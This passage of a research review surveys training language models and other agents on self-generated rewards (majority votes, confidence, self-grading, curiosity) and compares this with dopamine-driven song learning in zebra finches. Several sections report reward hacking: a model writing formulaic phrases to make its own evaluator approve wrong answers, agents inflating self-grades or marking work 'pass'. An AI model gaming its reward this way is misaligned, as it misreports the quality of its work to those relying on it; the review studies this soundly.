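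The evidence for this test is thin. With the faster settings that He and colleagues recommend, three of the seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than a difference between two groups of models. The researchers also say the test needs no answer key, but finding the collapse step, as they define it, requires comparing the rewards with the correct ones. A sudden rise in agreement might be a usable substitute for that comparison, since it coincided with the collapse in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues.

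### The same rewards on programming tasks

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only confidence rewards: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the fine-tuned model that had survived majority voting in the mathematics experiment, on 6,753 programming problems.

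Here the fine-tuning did not protect the model. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked early, reaching 16.6% after 30 steps with token-level entropy as the reward, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps with rewards from real tests. With self-certainty, it fell to 9.3% by step 200. Within 100 steps, all four rewards had shortened the model's outputs from about 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer, while outputs under real tests stayed at around 5,300. In longer runs with three of the rewards, outputs grew to nearly the 8,192-token limit and had almost no entropy left. He and colleagues had seen shortening and padding with different rewards in mathematics, but both can occur with the same reward.

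Training an agent on its own confidence can also make that confidence a less useful signal of correctness. After training with self-certainty, the model's confidence was higher for both correct and incorrect programs, and it distinguished between them less well than the confidence of a model trained on real tests.

Jin and colleagues also tested random rewards, which most of these studies did not. With a longer output limit, the same model reached 18.5% with real tests, 15.2% with random rewards and at most 14.5% with any confidence reward. Random rewards also did about as well as the confidence rewards for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. By this comparison, the confidence rewards were no better than random rewards for either model.

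Qwen3-4B was an exception. Self-certainty raised its score on one version of LiveCodeBench to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% with real tests, and the advantage lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two rewards led to nearly equal scores (26.3% and 26.5%). Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards work better in more capable models. That is possible, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit, and they did not test random rewards on Qwen3-4B.

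Small datasets gave less protection than in mathematics. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test set, the decline came later, but accuracy with self-certainty as the reward still fell from 16% to 10%. The difference between the two kinds of reward may explain this. Majority votes stop producing updates once all attempts agree, whereas confidence scores are almost never exactly equal, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

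They also tried confidence rewards as preparation for training on real tests. A model trained with self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1% after another 40 steps with real tests, about the same as a model trained on real tests throughout. After 105 steps of self-certainty, it reached only 12.0%. Stopping self-certainty training in time could therefore save some of the work of writing tests.

### Whether collapse can be avoided without outside information

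Several methods reportedly prevent the collapse, and some of them use correct answers to do it. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak accuracy by checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170. This works well because accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, but it uses correct answers to choose when to stop, so the improvement no longer depends on the model's self-evaluation alone.

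Two of their other remedies need no answer key. One labels each problem with the original model's majority vote before training and keeps those labels fixed. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with continually updated votes. A template answer now earns a reward only on the few problems where the original majority happened to give that answer. The other remedy trains only on the one-third of problems with the largest initial majorities. The model kept improving over three passes and did about as well as when trained on the whole set with correct answers. So the conclusion that collapse is unavoidable is too strong, at least for training runs of this length. He and colleagues varied how they trained on the reward, while fixed labels change the reward itself.

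Neither remedy corrects a wrong majority. Fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes in the reward throughout training, and a large majority can still be wrong, as the 32 problems chosen by He and colleagues show. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) has the same limit. It accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong and otherwise relies more on penalizing unlikely answers.

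*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards information by reducing all the sampled answers to a single winner. It proves that the resulting reward cannot contain more information about correctness than the outputs do, but by the data-processing inequality this holds for any other reward computed from those outputs. Using the samples better could make training more stable and still not show which of two popular answers is right.

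*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a rephrased version of each question and rewards answers that agree across versions. In experiments on three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable, while it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on the wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer in both versions. It can also bring in outside information if a stronger model or a person writes the new versions, because the writer must ensure that the right answer stays the same.

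*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the votes. Chance errors occur when a small sample produces a different winner from the answer the model would give most often, and bias occurs when that most frequent answer is wrong. Their method makes smaller updates on problems where the vote looks unreliable, and uses a cache to reduce forgetting. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method of this kind in 24 of 30 combinations of models and tests. It deals only with chance errors because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. He and colleagues likewise expect more from rewards that test the output itself, such as self-verification on arithmetic puzzles.

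## Experiments in which the agent grades its own work

Rewards for confidence and agreement favour whatever an agent already tends to produce. An agent that reads a finished output and answers a question about it makes a separate judgement, so it can reject even its own most common answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes an early use of such judgements as rewards, reinforcement learning contemplation (Pang and colleagues, 2024). A frozen copy of the model rated the model's outputs on a scale, and PPO trained the model to get higher ratings.

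In the same year, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model scored its own answers, and they used the scores to pair "preferred" answers with "rejected" ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answers more likely without using a separate reward model, and repeated the cycle.

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, point out that this method starts with supervised fine-tuning, which brings in an outside signal. When they applied the method to Qwen3-8B without that stage, the model's score fell from 52.4% to 51.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares two models' answers to general questions. A rival group's reimplementation may understate how well the method works, but the result suggests that the outside examples mattered.

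### Checking answers on arithmetic puzzles

Self-grading should work best where checking is much easier than solving. In a Countdown puzzle, the agent has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes searching, but checking that 25 + 3 × 7 = 46 is quick. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles. After the model wrote a solution, they used a second prompt to ask it whether the solution was correct. Both models solved more new puzzles after this training than after training with average log-probability as the reward.

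The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. It mentions a "ground truth scoring function" for computing rewards but also calls the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training". The reward was more plausibly the model's verdict, because He and colleagues measured how often the reward was accurate and compared self-verification with a separate run on ground-truth rewards. Neither step would make sense if a program had set the reward in both runs.

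Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the agent exploiting mistakes in its own checks. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The researchers interpret the recovery as resistance to reward hacking, but the accuracy figure is weak evidence for this, because a check that passes everything is right 55% of the time if the agent solves 55% of the puzzles. The rise in true success is stronger evidence, since a check that passed everything would have produced no updates.

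Success also depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version of the same model learned with both, and its accuracy rose from a little over 60% to more than 80%. Without an answer key, it would be hard to tell which prompt was working, because the agent's own grades could rise with either.

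### Asking whether the answer is correct

On school word problems, checking is less of a shortcut, because it means following much of the reasoning again. Rentschler and Roberts nevertheless found large gains on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a solution y to a problem x. The same model, with its current parameters, then read the problem and the solution, together with the question q, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of answering "Yes":

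$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q)$$

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and, over six runs, closely followed the accuracy of models rewarded for correct answers.

Part of the gain may have come from better formatting. A program extracted the final answer from the required box and showed it to the evaluator, which could easily mark down a solution with no boxed answer. A control run with the format reward from Shao and colleagues would have shown how much formatting contributed.

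When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that made it answer "Yes" when grading its own wrong solutions. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with statements regardless of their content.

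Using several evaluators did not prevent the collapse. When the reward was the average of scores from the agent and three frozen models from other families, it rose more smoothly, but the agent still found phrases that raised most of the evaluators' scores. This fits the theory section's point that an additional evaluator helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

A small number of known answers did help. In one experiment, the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness, although their method doesn't train those judgments directly.

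A simpler explanation is that the reward is a logarithm, so a confident "No" lowers it far more than persuasion can raise it. If a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward increases by 0.095. If the evaluator can identify the answer as wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001, the reward is 9.1 lower than at 0.90. One such loss cancels about 95 of the gains, so identifying wrong answers on roughly one problem in a hundred could be enough to keep persuasion from raising the average reward.

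### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

Self-grading can also measure something that an accurate answer key misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in each training problem, so an agent could earn the full reward by copying it and inventing a justification.

They then tested the trained models on problems that came with a random answer instead of the correct one. Models rewarded for matching the answer key tended to justify the random answer, as did models that graded themselves on correctness. Another model graded itself on whether its solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer was wrong. This model got more than 80% of the test problems right.

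Self-grading improved the agent here, even though the outside reward did not differ between good and bad work. However, the researchers chose the question the agent used to grade its work, so the agent was applying their standard.

Self-grading can lower performance if the model is asked the wrong question about its answers. Rentschler and Roberts also trained a model to answer questions about a passage of text using two rewards. One was for giving the exact answer, and the other depended on the model's own verdict on whether the passage supported its answer. On a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, the model scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for a model trained only on exact answers. But on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, it scored 24.2%, compared with 50.7% for the other model and 33.3% before training. This may be because passages rarely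 state the result of a calculation, which could have led the model to judge correct answers as unsupported.

### Comparing drafts

Summaries and stories have no single correct answer to check against, and comparing two drafts may be easier for a model than scoring each one. Ou and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-8B write four responses to each prompt and compare every pair four times. They swapped the order of the responses in half of the comparisons, because model judges often favour the response in a particular position. A response's reward was the share of all comparisons that it won.

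They also rewarded the judgements themselves. If R is the reward for a response, a judgement that picks one response over another earns

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \operatorname{sign}\big(R(\text{picked}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A judgement therefore earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts that ranking. The model was trained with GRPO on both kinds of reward at once. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled to adjust for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

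| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Full method | 59.9% |
| No reward for judgements | 54.5% |
| No reward for responses | 51.5% |
| No swapping of positions | 54.0% |

Rewarding consistent judgements helped, but like majority voting, it does not correct a systematic bias. A judge that always prefers the more flowery draft never contradicts its own ranking, so all its judgements earn +1. Because the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and training does not reduce the preference.

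Comparisons also produce a ranking when the responses are about equally good. If the judge ranks four responses consistently, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best is excellent or barely better than the worst. If all four are equally good, the ranking is mostly noise.

Ou and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on an outside reward that measures quality poorly, ROUGE-L, which scores how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the self-judging model's summaries to the ROUGE-L model's about 99% of the time. But the preferred model's summaries were almost five times as long, which may explain some of the preference. GPT-4o may also share some of Qwen's preferences, and only human readers could confirm that people would prefer the same summaries.

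### Grading with a rubric

A more detailed standard leaves less to the agent's taste. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations, each with a *rubric* annotated by physicians, which lists what a good response should and should not contain. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier conversations. The model wrote four responses to each and then judged whether they met each criterion. If criterion i is worth pᵢ points, the reward is

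$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. Some criteria have negative points. For example, a response that earns 7 of 10 possible points but loses 5 for a dangerous recommendation scores 0.2.

GPT-4.1 then graded the models on 1,000 harder conversations. The untrained model scored 0.147. Training with grades from a frozen copy of the original model raised the score to 0.446, and training with the model's own current grades raised it to between 0.486 and 0.500. The physicians' criteria contain a great deal of outside information, since they already identify which warnings matter and the agent only has to decide whether a response mentions them. Training on synthetic conversations and criteria also helped, but less.

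The responses grew longer throughout training until they reached the length limit. They became more complete and took better account of context, but they were also less concise, less clear and harder to read. This is predictable when points are added up for separate criteria, because an extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion, and its length loses points only if the rubric penalizes it. Ye and colleagues found that communication criteria made up less than a tenth of the rubrics in the test. Scores continued to rise after the responses had reached the limit, so length does not account for the whole gain.

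Other experiments controlled length by measuring it. Ou and colleagues counted a comparison only if the two responses were within about 20% of each other in length, and gave more credit to a shorter winner. Without these rules, the average summary grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator each solution's character count and also asked it whether the count was between 200 and 500. This nearly halved the length of the solutions without a significant loss of accuracy.

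### Inflated and corrupted grades

Qwen3-32B gave the responses it wrote before training a score of 0.288 on the harder HealthBench conversations, about twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Generous grading has no effect on training if it raises every score equally, but it becomes a problem when the agent can gain extra points without doing better work.

The most direct way to have an agent grade its own work is to make the grade part of the output that earns the reward. Suppose 40% of the program-writing agent's programs are good. It ends each program with "pass" or "fail", and "pass" earns a reward of 1. At first it writes "pass" after 80% of its good programs and 30% of its bad ones, so 32% of all outputs are good programs marked "pass" and 18% are bad programs marked "pass".

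All of these outputs receive the same reward. Under the idealized update from the theory section, which preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs, the agent would eventually mark everything "pass", and 64% of its programs would be good. In practice, it may learn to write "pass" after any program long before it learns to write better programs. It would then stop improving with close to 40% of its programs good. Writing "pass" has the same effect as the "all tests pass" comment in the section on unreliable verifiers.

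The experiments above avoid this by asking for the grade in a separate prompt and not rewarding the agent for a high grade as such. The agent can still raise its grades by doing whatever the evaluator overvalues. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, studied this in text games, including one in which the agent explores a house and cooks a meal. The game's score changes only after a few important actions, so at the end of each episode the model reviewed the whole episode and graded each action +1 or −1. PPO trained the model on these grades combined with the game's score.

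Llama 3 8B graded its own actions in a game and rated checking which items it was carrying as useful 81% of the time. These checks rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training with its own grades. The model graded up to 60% of its actions as useful, but it completed less of the game than a version with stricter grading.

The stricter version received an additional reward when its grades matched its results. If p is the share of the game's maximum score it earned and s is the share of its actions it graded as useful, this calibration reward is

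$$r_C = 2\,\operatorname{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p - s|,\,0,\,1\big) - 1$$

where the clip function keeps its first argument between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 30% of the points and approves of 35% of its actions receives the full reward of 1. If it approves of 60% of its actions, it receives 0.2, and if it approves of 90%, it receives −1. With this reward, checking fell to 14.3% of actions.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on random and inverted grades. The table shows how well each model did on new cooking games and how often its grades matched human labels on 764 actions.

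| Rewards during training | Success in new games | Accuracy of grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game score only | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Game score and own grades | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| Game score and calibrated own grades | 28.9% | 72.3% |
| Game score and random grades | 19.0% | 64.2% |
| Game score and inverted grades | 0.2% | 57.9% |

Without calibration, the model's own grades added only about one point. Random grades did not help, but the agent kept some of the benefit of the game's score. Inverted grades left the agent almost unable to play, even though the game's score was still part of the reward. Only 2.8% of its commands were valid, and only 2.5% of its grades could be read, so the accuracy figure in the last row covers only those grades. A likely reason is that a nonsensical command is easy to recognize as useless, so inverted grading rewards it more reliably than it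 rewards a subtle mistake.

In a second game, ScienceWorld, training on the game's score alone reduced the same model's success on new tasks from 31.8% to 20.0%. When training also used the model's own grades, success was 33.7% with uncalibrated grades and 38.2% with calibrated ones. An agent's judgement can therefore help considerably when an accurate outside reward is too sparse to learn from.

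Calibration requires an outside score that tracks quality. If the game had awarded points at random, the calibration reward would have taught the agent to match its grades to random scores. If the score had been inverted, the reward would have taught the agent to give its failures high grades.

### Whether the evaluator should change during training

When an agent grades its own work with its current parameters, the evaluator changes as the agent trains, and it could improve with practice or become easier to fool. Four experiments compare ways of handling this.

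| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts, school mathematics | Frozen copy or current model | Little difference |
| Ye and colleagues, medical conversations | Frozen copy or current model | 0.446 or 0.486–0.500 |
| Ou and colleagues, general questions | Judgements unrewarded or rewarded for consistency | 54.5% or 59.9% |
| Yao and colleagues, cooking game | Grades unrewarded or rewarded for matching the score | 25.6% or 28.9% |

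The more adaptable evaluator did not do worse in any of them. In the medical experiment, the model's agreement with physicians' grades rose during training, along with the length of the responses, although nothing trained it to grade. Ye and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which better grading leads to better responses and vice versa. They also trained the model to reproduce grades from GPT-4.1, which improved the responses of Qwen3-8B but made those of Qwen3-32B worse, perhaps because the larger model already graded well enough.

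Neither a changing evaluator nor a frozen one is guaranteed to be safe. The collapse on school mathematics occurred with a changing evaluator, and accuracy peaked and then declined when Rentschler and Roberts used frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as evaluators. An agent has time to find a frozen evaluator's weaknesses, while a changing evaluator's weaknesses may shift but do not necessarily disappear.

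### Improving through memory

An agent can also improve from one episode to the next without changing its parameters, by writing notes and reading them later. No training takes place, so a spurious reward cannot distort the agent's parameters, but the agent can still mislead itself by writing down the wrong lesson. In *Reflexion* (2023), an early example, Shinn and colleagues had language agents write reflections on feedback from their attempts and keep these reflections for later attempts.

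Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, applied a related idea to office work, such as preparing reports from spreadsheets. The benchmark's grader scores the finished work, but the agent never sees those scores. It has to work out from the task what good work would require and then build its own tests. Each round proceeds in several steps:

1. Three language-model reviewers list what the task requires, first from the task alone and then after seeing a few initial attempts.
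2. A builder turns each requirement into a check, which may be a program or a question for a model. Every check has to report its evidence. If a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, for example, a check can recalculate the rate from the source data and report that it should be 78%.
3. The system tests the checks on deliberately good, faulty and borderline examples, and repairs those that give the wrong result.
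4. The checks are then frozen. The agent produces one version of the work from the task alone, one that it revises in response to the checks, and one that follows a separate suggestion. The reviewers choose among them, but cannot choose a version that fails a test the plain version passes.
5. Lessons about building checks go into memory for the next round.

Among pairs of outputs that the hidden grader ranked differently, the checks gave the same order or a tie in 82.3% of cases on one benchmark and 80.5% on the other. These figures may somewhat overstate the checks' accuracy because they include ties and because the system may have seen some of the outputs while building the checks.

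The table shows the average scores and the share of tasks on which all three runs passed. "Always revise" means delivering the revised version every time.

| | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, baseline | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Average score, always revise | 81.1 | 91.0 |
| Average score, chosen version | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| All three runs passed, baseline | 45.0% | 78.4% |
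| All three runs passed, always revise | 56.0% | 87.5% |
| All three runs passed, chosen version | 54.0% | 83.7% |

The average score rose slightly, and on the first benchmark the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Consistency improved more, but mostly because of revision. Choosing among the versions recovered 26% and 39% of the difference between a random choice and the best available version.

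The system also uses many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues do not compare it with other methods that use the same number of calls. They cite a finding by Stechly and colleagues (2025) that simply prompting a model again can account for gains attributed to its self-criticism. Their main results do not separate the effect of the stored lessons from that of the checks and revisions.

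Saved judgements can preserve mistakes. When the system repairs its checks, it rejects any change that would alter the result on an example where they already agree with labels from other language models. Feng and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of those labels. If the models wrongly label a sound report as faulty and a check agrees with them, the system will reject a later repair that judges the report correctly. It can revise its checks more freely between rounds, but it would first need evidence that the label was wrong. The system also cannot detect a requirement that none of the reviewers thought of.

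## Built-in evaluators in simulated agents, animals and people

In the self-grading experiments, researchers chose the question the agent used to evaluate its own work. Other agents already have an evaluator when they start practising. A young zebra finch, for example, turns babbling into a precise song over about two months, although nobody feeds it for singing well. It clearly improves by an internal standard, but its improvement doesn't explain where that standard came from.

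### Rewards that evolution or a search selects

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which scored the organism's situation. When an action raised this score, learning made that action more likely. An organism could not check whether its evaluation network was good, but a network that gave high scores to danger would train the organism to seek danger and would rarely reach the next generation. Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those that could do only one.

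Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Let F be a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life history h. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the fittest lives when the agent learns from it:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[F(h)\mid r, E]\,\big]$$

where E is an environment drawn from those the agent might be born into. The agent itself never observes F. Singh and colleagues looked for r* by trying every reward function in a large set and measuring the average fitness that resulted.

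In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added one point of fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. These were the rewards in the best of 3,240 functions:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the 0.04 penalty for thirst was the difference that mattered. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone also penalized thirst. Other reward functions rewarded drinking so strongly that the agent did not eat often enough.

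An agent rewarded only for eating should also learn that it needs water if it has unlimited time. The reward for drinking is a shortcut for an agent with one lifetime and a simple learning rule. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, argues more generally that well-designed internal rewards, which can differ from the designer's goals, help agents with such limits perform better.

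Another experiment is closer to the problem of an uninformative reward. The grid held two boxes, and to eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent rewarded only for eating received a constant reward during that half. When food appeared, the agent still had to learn that opening boxes was useful.

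The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. An agent with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of its life, when there was no food, and its fitness rose at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared.

That agent improved while its fitness stayed at zero, but its reward function contained information about food. The search that chose it had simulated whole lifetimes, counted the meals in the second half, and kept the function that led to the most. Choosing one function out of 54,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, so an evaluator can work with very little outside information, provided it is the right information. If food had appeared only in boxes that the agent had left alone, the same search would have chosen a reward function that discouraged opening them, and the agent would have practised leaving them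 closed.

A selected reward that helped an agent's ancestors may also stop helping the agent if the behaviour needed for survival changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement learning agents with a simplified evolutionary process in a world where such changes can occur.

### Curiosity in video games

No search for high scores produced the reward used by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, on curiosity alone. The agent tried to predict what would happen next, and its reward was the size of its mistake:

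$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ the agent's action, φ a network that condenses a screen into a list of features, and f the agent's prediction of the next screen's features. As f improves, the agent gets less reward in familiar situations, so it has to find new ones.

The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal, because it can reveal a lot about the score. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive will get a high score.

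The curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned by predicting their own actions, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In *Super Mario Bros.*, curious agents discovered 11 levels in a larger training run.

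In *Breakout*, each broken brick earns points and makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so dying earns little curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward tracks the score in many games because designers build games that lead players from one new thing to the next. In games where designers apparently had not done this, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent could score lower than random play.

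Unpredictability can also come from sources that teach the agent nothing. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, learning became much slower, though some agents reached the goal consistently after a long time.

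The television is attractive because no amount of learning makes it predictable. Say it has eight equally likely channels, and surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. Even a perfect predictor gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so it earns ln 8, or about 2.1, on every press. The agent earns almost nothing in a corridor it knows well. Using features that focus on what the agent controls doesn't solve the problem, because the agent controls when the channel changes.

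A curious agent that wrote programs could have the same problem. It might explore useful techniques at first, but a program that prints random numbers would stay surprising longer than any of them.

### How a zebra finch learns its song

A male zebra finch learns a courtship song from an adult tutor. He usually memorizes it by about 35 days old, then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days. The two stages depend on partly different connections in the brain. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports that cutting one auditory pathway disrupted learning if it was done before the bird had memorized the song, but not afterwards.

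Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in the midbrains of 26 zebra finches to find out how a bird evaluates its singing (*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, 2016). This region contains neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that in other animals signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected. As a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one chosen syllable, at random, about 44% of the time, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake.

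Seventeen of the neurons responded. Their firing fell by an average of 75% just after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, their firing rose by an average of 77% when the distortion would have occurred. Of the 14 neurons that the researchers could trace to Area X, a region needed for song learning, 13 were among these 17.

These responses resemble the advantage in reinforcement learning. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a clean syllable is 0.49 better than average when distortion occurs 49% of the time, and 0.20 better when it occurs 20% of the time. When Gadagkar and colleagues used these two rates on different syllables of the same song, clean syllables raised firing by 67% and 22%, which is roughly the predicted ratio. The fit was worse for distorted syllables. They should have been 0.51 and 0.80 below average, but firing fell by about the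 same amount for both, 59% and 63%. Dopamine neurons that respond to food and juice also scale weakly with how much worse than expected an outcome is, perhaps because firing cannot fall below zero.

The birds seem to treat the noise as bad only in relation to what they were trying to sing, rather than disliking the sound itself. The neurons did not respond to the noise when a silent bird heard a recording of its own song, distorted or not. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that song-like noise makes birds change the pitch of a syllable, yet they prefer to spend time in a place where it plays.

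Distorted sound can also fool this evaluator. Gadagkar and colleagues distorted a syllable only when its pitch was low, and the birds sang it higher. On days when they distorted high versions instead, the birds sang it lower. Neither pitch was better, but the birds learned from what they heard, much as an agent with a faulty reward sensor would.

### Recordings from birds that are still learning

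The adult birds had already learned their songs. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X in six juveniles between 61 and 100 days old. The researchers described each rendition of a syllable by 124 acoustic measurements, and compared its distance from the bird's eventual adult version of that syllable with the average distance of the previous 11 renditions.

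Dopamine rose after unusually close renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after unusually distant ones for all 25. Over the next several hundred renditions, a syllable also tended to move in the direction that had gone with high dopamine. (In an author correction, the researchers later reported that a file conversion had clipped 15.9% of the audio data. They redid the analyses and reached the same conclusions.)

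The comparison uses the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's, so it is weaker evidence of a good standard than it looks. If dopamine drives learning, the final song would be close to the renditions that dopamine had favoured, even if the signal had nothing to do with the tutor. A further analysis helps because it does use the tutor's song. When a syllable was taking on a sound from the tutor's version, the renditions that contained the sound came with more dopamine than those that did not.

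Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that dopamine causes this learning, which would require switching dopamine on or off during development. Other experiments have intervened in the system. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) damaged a brain area that sends signals to the dopamine neurons and responds to distorted feedback only during singing, and the birds then learned songs much less well. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) report that blocking dopamine signals at the start of song sequences made adult song deteriorate gradually and severely. The timing suggests that these signals may do more than grade finished syllables.

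How the brain compares a sound with a memory is still unknown. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the same circuit stores the tutor's song and detects errors. In its computer model, the circuit hears the tutor while receiving a timing signal from the areas that control singing, and learns to use that signal to cancel the sound it expects. A perfect copy of the song then produces little activity, while a mistake produces activity that the circuit fails to cancel. The agent can practise using a reward that is higher when less activity remains.

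Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons fitted best, and its error signal was enough to train a simple reinforcement learning agent to reproduce the tutor's song. When the researchers removed the memory of the tutor from the trained circuit, it still produced error signals, but the sound with the smallest error moved from the tutor's song towards silence. An agent practising with that circuit would presumably learn to raise its internal reward by singing less.

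### People who practise without feedback

People can also get better at telling similar images apart without being told which of their answers are right. Guggenmos and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* that confidence takes the place of reward. On this account, a judgement that feels more certain than usual strengthens the visual processing that produced it, and the brain's reward system carries the confidence signal.

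A standard model of perception shows why this could work. Suppose a person has to decide whether a faint pattern tilts left or right. The evidence x that reaches the person is a number with random noise of standard deviation 1, centred on +0.5 for patterns that tilt right and −0.5 for those that tilt left. Someone who answers "right" whenever x is positive will be correct 69% of the time. The chance of being correct on a particular pattern is

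$$P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|x|}}$$

which is 62% when the evidence has a strength of 0.5 and 88% when it has a strength of 2. If confidence follows the strength of the evidence, correct answers will on average earn more of this internal reward.

Suppose the person's eyesight always adds 1 to x. Patterns that tilt left will then look as if they tilt right 69% of the time. The evidence for these wrong answers will have an average strength of about 1.0, compared with 0.64 for the correct ones, so rewarding confidence will reinforce the mistake. Practice without feedback would then make the bias harder to lose. Training language models on their own confidence has the same weakness.

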